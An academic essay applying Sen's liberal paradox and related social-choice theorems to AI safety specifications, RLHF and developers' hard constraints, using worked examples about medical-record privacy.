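In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights*, Dennis Mueller complains that neither Sen nor his critics had discussed where the rights in the paradox come from. He traces them to a contract that all members of a community accept because they expect its rights to advance their interests. Suzumura and Yoshihara let people value rights apart from their results, whereas Mueller explains both the origin and the usefulness of rights in utilitarian terms. He expects well-chosen constitutional rights to conflict with efficiency only rarely and with little loss.

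Framers might accept a right that occasionally conflicts with efficiency if it usually makes people better off. Suppose that a right to choose one's own wall colour makes each neighbour better off by 5 in 99 cases out of 100, because people normally care most about their own walls. In the remaining case, both care more about each other's walls, and the right makes each of them worse off by 5. Each person's expected gain is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 5 = 4.9, so a community could reasonably adopt the right even though it knows that some neighbours will eventually end up in an inefficient equilibrium.

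Mueller and Suzumura do not contradict each other here, because the impossibility theorems do not establish how often conflicts occur or how much harm they cause. Mueller's question is usually more useful for designing actual institutions, and it makes the requirement of unrestricted domain seem excessive.

The argument is least convincing for the rights people need most. In a deeply intolerant society, many people may care more about their neighbours' religion than about their own, so conflicts over religious freedom would be common and cause significant losses of welfare. Framers who looked only at expected welfare might then leave religion unprotected. The requirement that everyone accept the contract gives a religious minority some defence, because it can refuse to sign. But people who do not yet know which religion they will have may expect to be in the majority, and so agree to a constitution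 that leaves them unprotected if they end up in the minority.

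## Personal protections as hard constraints on an AI system

A constitutional right can be workable even if it makes everyone worse off in one case out of a hundred. When that case comes up, people put up with the outcome or amend the constitution. But if the designers of a computer program make both the right and the Pareto principle hard constraints, the program has no acceptable policy in that case, because every acceptable policy must satisfy both constraints and the program cannot trade either against other goals.

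Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that come with a proof that they meet such constraints. In this approach, called guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, in a form that other people can check.

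### From societies to specifications

Sen's theorem is about societies, so applying it to a safety specification is an inference. In this application, the social states become the effects that the system could bring about. A right over x and y becomes a veto that depends on its holder's preference. If A holds the right and prefers x to y, the system must not bring about y when x is available. The Pareto principle forbids any effect that everyone likes less than another available effect.

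Unrestricted domain becomes the requirement that the specification be satisfiable for every preference profile of the people affected. Designers have as good a reason to want this as the framers of a constitution, because a guarantee that holds only if nobody is meddlesome depends on an assumption about people that no proof about the software can establish. If no policy satisfies the specification at some profile, every candidate system will fail verification, and only changing the specification will fix this.

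Testing can easily miss the problem. In the book example, only two of the 36 profiles without ties produce a conflict. Ten tests on randomly chosen profiles would miss both more than half the time, since (34/36)¹⁰ is about 0.56. A program can check all 36, but the number of profiles grows quickly with more people or more states. Ten people who each rank three states have more than 60 million profiles without ties, and two people who each rank ten states have about 13 trillion.

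### Four ways to protect a record

Suppose A and B are siblings, and an AI system can estimate their family's risk of a hereditary disease from either sibling's medical record. It may use A's record (a), B's record (b) or neither (n), in which case it makes no estimate. The siblings value the outcomes as follows.

| | a | b | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A wants the system to use neither record but is protective of B, and would rather it use A's record than B's. B wants an estimate, preferably from A's record. Each has the right to decide whether the system uses their own record or none. A and B have the same rankings as Prude and Lewd, respectively, with the use of a record in place of reading the book.

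A designer could write the two protections into a specification in at least four ways.

| Specification | What the system may do | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes and efficiency | Nothing is acceptable | – | – |
| Vetoes alone | b | 1 | 2 |
| Vetoes that people can waive by agreement | a | 2 | 3 |
| Fixed prohibitions on using either record | n | 3 | 1 |

Under the first specification, A's veto excludes a, B's veto excludes n, and efficiency excludes b because both siblings prefer a. The specification would be unsatisfiable at this profile even if each requirement were allowed to fail one time in a million. If the system chooses among the three outcomes at random, each outcome still violates exactly one requirement, so the probabilities of the three violations add up to 1, and at least one requirement must fail at least a third of the time.

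The second specification drops efficiency. The system uses B's record, although both siblings would be better off if it used A's. An engineer might not notice the inefficiency, because systems with hard constraints usually discard every option that violates one and then optimise among the rest. Only b remains, so it is trivially the best permitted option. This design resembles Nozick's view of rights and is coherent, but its designers should not advertise it as Pareto efficient.

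Under the third specification, A agrees to waive the veto on condition that the system leaves B's record alone. Both siblings gain 1 compared with b. A system that maximised total value would also choose a, which scores 5 against 4 for n and 3 for b, but it would do so without asking A. The agreement is easier to police than the one between Prude and Lewd, because the system carries it out and nobody has to watch what people do at home. But B can still bluff. Suppose B actually prefers n to b. If B admits this, the two vetoes leave only n. If B claims to prefer b, A may waive the veto to protect B's record, and B gets a. This is Angelina's trick against Edwin, and it has the same risk. If A refuses to waive the veto, the system uses B's record, which is B's worst outcome.

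The fourth specification forbids the system to use either record, whatever anybody wants. The system can satisfy it at every profile by doing nothing. Here the result is also efficient, because n is A's favourite. But if A ranked a first instead, both siblings would prefer a to n, and the system would still have to refuse, because the prohibition gives them no say over the records.

### Refusals and entitlements

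B's right in the first specification is stronger than most privacy rights. It lets B insist that the system use B's record when the alternative is to use none. If each sibling can instead only refuse, so that A may insist on n over a and B on n over b, these weaker rights never conflict with the Pareto principle. The states that nobody ranks below n, which include n itself, must contain at least one that no other state in the group dominates. No refusal excludes that state. Nothing outside the group dominates it either, because a state that everyone preferred to it would also be one that nobody ranked below n. In the example, the system uses neither record.

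This argument holds only if there is a single fallback. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies changes that society may favour only if everyone consents, such as an increase in surveillance. Its proof that such vetoes can conflict with unanimity uses only three states, which could be no surveillance, some and full. Suppose one person ranks them, from best to worst, full, none, some, and another ranks them some, full, none. The first person's objection puts none above some, and the second person's puts some above full. Yet both prefer full surveillance to none, which completes a loop. The loop is possible because people can refuse each increase separately, so their objections have different fallbacks.

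Curello and Sinander respond by weakening the unanimity condition so that a unanimous preference counts only if no chain of objections runs the other way. Rules that meet this condition exist when the states form a single scale, as levels of surveillance do, but not for most other arrangements. A right to insist on the status quo is less demanding, however, than a right to object at every step.

Refusals also conflict with efficiency when the system can use several records at once. Suppose that each record the system uses is worth 2 to each sibling, because it improves the estimate, but costs its owner 3 in lost privacy. The values are then

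| | Uses B's record | Does not use B's record |
|---|---|---|
| Uses A's record | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| Does not use A's record | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Each sibling does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Their refusals rule out every outcome in which the system uses either record. Efficiency rules out the remaining outcome, in which it uses neither, because both siblings would prefer that it use both records. This is Gibbard's wall-colour conflict in another form, and probably the one designers are most likely to meet, because many people want medical research to have plenty of data but would rather keep their own records out of it.

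### Checking the rights in advance

Designers can find some conflicts before they know anyone's preferences. They can check whether the rights are coherent, meaning that no loop runs through more than one person's rights.

When the system can use only one record, the two rights form a path from a to n to b. This path has no loop, so the rights pass the test. If the system can use both records, each sibling has a right over two pairs, as in Gibbard's example of the two rooms. The rights then fail the test even if efficiency is not required.

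A standard algorithm from graph theory can run this test on larger specifications. It represents states as points and rights as lines between them, then divides the diagram into blocks, groups of lines in which any two are on a common loop. The rights are coherent if no two people have rights over the same pair of states and each block contains only one person's lines. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the diagram, so the test is much faster than trying every profile, but the diagram becomes huge when many people have many independent choices.

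The single-record example passes and still conflicts with efficiency, so a designer cannot guarantee both the rights and efficiency at every profile. The designer has to change the rights, change the efficiency requirement, or limit the guarantee to fewer profiles.

### Rights over propositions

A specification usually lists statements that must be true, such as "the system does not use A's record", rather than ranking complete states. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) is therefore especially relevant, because it presents a version of the paradox for groups that accept or reject logically connected propositions. An accepted proposition can be something the group believes or something it wants to make true.

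In their version of the book example, Lewd and Prude each have a copy. The propositions are l (Lewd reads), p (Prude reads) and "if l, then p". Lewd accepts all three. Prude rejects l and p but accepts the conditional, because if Lewd is going to read the book, Prude wants to know what is in it. Lewd has the right to decide l, so the group accepts l. Prude has the right to decide p, so the group rejects p. Both accept "if l, then p", so the group accepts it too. The group's three decisions are inconsistent, because l and "if l, then p" together imply p.

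The same problem arises more simply if both siblings want an estimate, which requires at least one record, but each wants the system to use the other's. Their rights forbid the system to use either record, but unanimity requires it to use at least one.

Dietrich and List describe exactly when this can happen. Two propositions are conditionally dependent if one can accept or reject each of them so that the two decisions together contradict some further set of propositions, though each decision alone is consistent with it. For example, "the system uses A's record" and "the system uses B's record" are conditionally dependent when "the system uses at least one record" is also to be decided, because rejecting both contradicts it. An agenda is the set of propositions to be decided, along with their negations, and it is connected if every two propositions in it are conditionally dependent.

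Their theorem shows that if the agenda is connected, no rule can always give consistent results while handling every profile of consistent and complete individual opinions, letting each of two people decide at least one proposition, and accepting everything that is unanimous. To prove this, let one person decide p and another decide q. Because p and q are conditionally dependent, there is a view on p, a view on q and a further set of propositions Y that are inconsistent together, though each view alone is consistent with Y. Suppose the first person holds that view on p, the second holds that view on q, both accept Y, and everyone else copies one of them. Each person is consistent, but the group must accept both views because of the two people's rights and Y because it is unanimous, so its result is inconsistent.

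If the agenda is not connected, a suitable rule exists. One such rule lets two people each decide one of a pair of propositions that are not conditionally dependent, and the group accepts any other proposition only if everyone accepts it. Sen's theorem is a special case in which the propositions have the form "x is better than y".

The impossibility also holds when the rights belong to two separate subgroups instead of two people. It holds even when each right is only a veto, meaning that the group may not accept what the holder rejects, as long as the group has to settle every question on its agenda. An AI system that must either use a record or leave it alone has to settle that question, so weakening the rights to vetoes would not obviously help its designers.

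Dietrich and List also provide a test of the rights alone. Rights pass if the combined result is consistent whatever consistent decisions people make within their own spheres. The siblings' rights over two independent records pass because the system can carry out all four combinations of permission and refusal. The same choices failed the loop test when the rights covered pairs of states. This seems to be because a right over a proposition lets A say yes or no to the use of A's record, whereas decisiveness over pairs also lets A's answer depend on what happens to B's. Writing protections as statements about each person's own record therefore removes one source of conflict. However, if the system could use only one record, both siblings might say yes, and the rights would fail this test too.

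Adding unanimity requires much more. A rule can respect both particular rights and unanimity at every profile only if no proposition in one person's sphere is conditionally dependent on any proposition in another's. Dietrich and List compare this to people living on separate Robinson Crusoe islands and consider such cases rare. For the two records, the rights meet the condition if the only questions are whether to use A's and whether to use B's. They no longer meet it if the specification adds the question of whether to produce an estimate.

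People's attitudes can help make rights compatible with unanimity, as they did in Sen's own solution. It is enough that the rights are consistent and that at least one person's opinions leave room for every possible exercise of other people's rights. A system might encourage such opinions by asking people only about their own affairs, but its designers would have to choose the questions carefully. If A refuses to share a record and is also asked whether the system should produce an estimate, A's yes amounts to demanding B's record. The group must also be willing to leave some propositions undecided.

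The same theorem applies to expertise. Dietrich and List imagine a committee in which half the members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The first half think emissions exceed the threshold but that this would not cause warming. The second half think exceeding the threshold would cause warming but that emissions are below it. If the committee defers to each half on its own subject, it concludes that there will be warming, which every member denies. So a world model, like a specification, could have this problem if its builders deferred to different experts on different claims. The remedy may differ, because for expert rights one can ask which procedure is more likely to find the truth. Herzberg (2014) proved in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?* that the paradox also arises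 for rules that combine people's probability estimates instead of yes-or-no answers.

### Mishra's argument about human feedback

Most of the discussion of Sen's theorem in AI concerns training, not verified specifications. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use the second model's scores to train the first. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied both Arrow's and Sen's theorems to this method and concluded that a democratic version of it cannot let more than one person's private ethical preferences prevail.

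Mishra's example has two evaluators and three possible outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that its agenda is complicated and fits neither description (3). Evaluator A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and evaluator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that individual rights put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this ordering is inconsistent with the Pareto principle.

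As printed, the example contains no conflict. The evaluators agree only in preferring 3 to 1, and the rights already put 3 above 1. Output 2 violates neither right, and no other output is better for both evaluators. To reproduce Sen's cycle, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. Both evaluators would then prefer 1 to 2, which would exclude output 2, the only one left. But B's favorite output would then be the statement that the party is fascist, which is strange for someone whom Mishra describes as strongly opposed to that view.

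One can repair the rankings, but it is harder to justify giving either evaluator a right over these outputs. A liberal gives Prude a say over whether he reads the book because that is his own business, but what a shared model tells everyone about a political party is not one evaluator's private business. Mishra suggests that A may not want to reveal a political opinion, but the model's answer does not reveal what A thinks. If A has a claim to decide that answer, so does every other user, and they cannot all decide it.

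Mishra also mentions a student who does not want to encounter language they consider racist. This is closer to a private matter, especially if each student can have different settings. A social state would then list what the model says to each user, like Gibbard's list of wall colours, and each user could have a right over their own entry. The theorem would apply to these rights, but a conflict would arise only if users cared about what the model says to other people. This is quite possible with politics, where someone may mind a neighbour's sources of information more than their own.

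Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that it is hard to decide what the alternatives are. The alternatives could be all possible settings of a model's parameters, individual responses to a prompt, or probability distributions over responses. How they are defined seems to determine whether personal rights can appear at all, because a single response shown to everybody has no part that belongs to one user.

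Mishra's wider conclusion, that any system trained with human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect, is too strong. Sen's theorem implies only that no rule can guarantee both the rights and the Pareto principle at every profile of preferences. A rule can respect any coherent set of rights for any number of people if it gives up the Pareto principle, and it can often satisfy both when people care mainly about their own settings. Building models for narrower groups of users, as Mishra recommends, might still be sensible, but it would reduce the conflict only if the people in each group cared less about one another's settings.

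### Efficiency and rights in recent work

Recent research on social choice for AI covers efficiency much more than rights. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the input, Pᵢ is what stakeholder i wants, and Y is the output. It discusses five criteria for judging such systems, namely anonymity, participation, unanimity, majority rule and Pareto efficiency. None of these lets an individual alone decide a private matter. Bachmann and colleagues also note that an efficient outcome can be ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for everybody else.

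Personal rights would violate anonymity, the requirement that the outcome not depend on who holds which preferences. In the single-record example, the vetoes alone lead the system to use B's record, but they lead it to use A's if the siblings exchange rankings. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always appropriate, because an AI system may affect some people more than others. Privacy is another reason to doubt it, since a system should pay attention to whose record it is.

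Their approach to testing also differs greatly from imposing a hard constraint. They consider it unreasonable to demand perfect guarantees from complex and partly random systems, so they propose counting how often a system violates each criterion on a sample of inputs. One efficiency test compares the output with what the system would have produced had it ignored the stakeholders. If all the stakeholders prefer the output that ignored them, listening to them has made things worse. One could measure violations of a right in the same way. This would be useful evidence about ordinary use, but a low violation rate in a sample would not show that the criteria are compatible at every profile.

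Even without rights, training may fail to produce efficient results. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as voters who compare a model's responses. A reward model learns from these comparisons by minimising its total penalty for getting them wrong. The reward model may not give one response a higher reward than another even when every principle favours it. Earlier work had found that this can happen with linear reward models, and Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it can also happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks.

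In their construction for polynomials, one voter has two thirds of the weight and the other has one third. The voters disagree about every pair of responses except one, and the two responses in that pair are almost identical. The disputed comparisons largely determine the rewards, so a model with limited flexibility ranks the undisputed pair in the wrong order. Hollender and Kraiczy restored efficiency for linear rewards by assuming idealised training data, in which comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. Their result gives a practical reason to ask separately whether a specification can be satisfied and whether a particular training method will satisfy it, two questions that Sen's theorem joins.

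The theorem might also apply to the principles themselves. Suppose a developer ranks one pair of responses by a privacy principle alone and another pair by an honesty principle alone. If the principles could rank responses in any way, these two rankings would, for some prompt, conflict with a comparison on which all the principles agree. In practice, each principle's meaning limits how it can rank responses, so the conflict may never occur, but the developer would need to show this.

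Another proposal is to stop deriving the system's goals from people's preferences alone. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends a prescriptive approach, in which outside considerations also shape the collective result, and suggests that this approach falls outside the framework of the impossibility theorem. Whether it escapes Sen's theorem depends on which of the theorem's requirements the outside considerations replace. A fixed ban on using medical records avoids the paradox because it no longer guarantees efficiency or lets people decide about their own records. Extra information would not help a system that still had to obey every veto and every unanimous preference, since those two requirements already exclude all the options.

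*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) puts rights into the definition of efficiency. Each person ranks combinations of goods and autonomy rights, and an arrangement is an "autonomy-Pareto optimum" if no feasible alternative is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else. Some rights are non-fungible, meaning no amount of goods can exactly compensate for a change in them. Under this definition, rights count when society compares outcomes, but their holders do not get vetoes. The model also omits the preferences behind Sen's paradox, because each person ranks only their own goods and rights. It would have to be extended to include A's concern about B's record.

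### Rules that developers publish

Anthropic already uses the term "hard constraint" for some of the rules it sets for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and is used in training. According to Fortune (2026), its hard constraints include never giving meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack.

A rule of this kind limits what Claude itself may do, regardless of what the people affected prefer, and gives none of them a veto over the outcome. It therefore resembles the fixed prohibition on using either sibling's record. A system can obey any number of such rules at once if refusing to act violates none of them, so Sen's theorem gives no reason to expect a contradiction among them. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals, so the company intends these constraints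 to be hard but has not proved that they are.

Refusal would no longer always be safe if a developer added rules that refusing could break, such as one entitling B to an estimate from B's own record, or one forbidding any outcome that all users like less than an available alternative. Either rule could make doing nothing unacceptable, as B's veto did in the single-record example and efficiency did when the system could use both records. A developer who wants refusal to remain safe at every profile can still pursue efficiency and honour people's requests, but only as goals that give way when they conflict with a prohibition.
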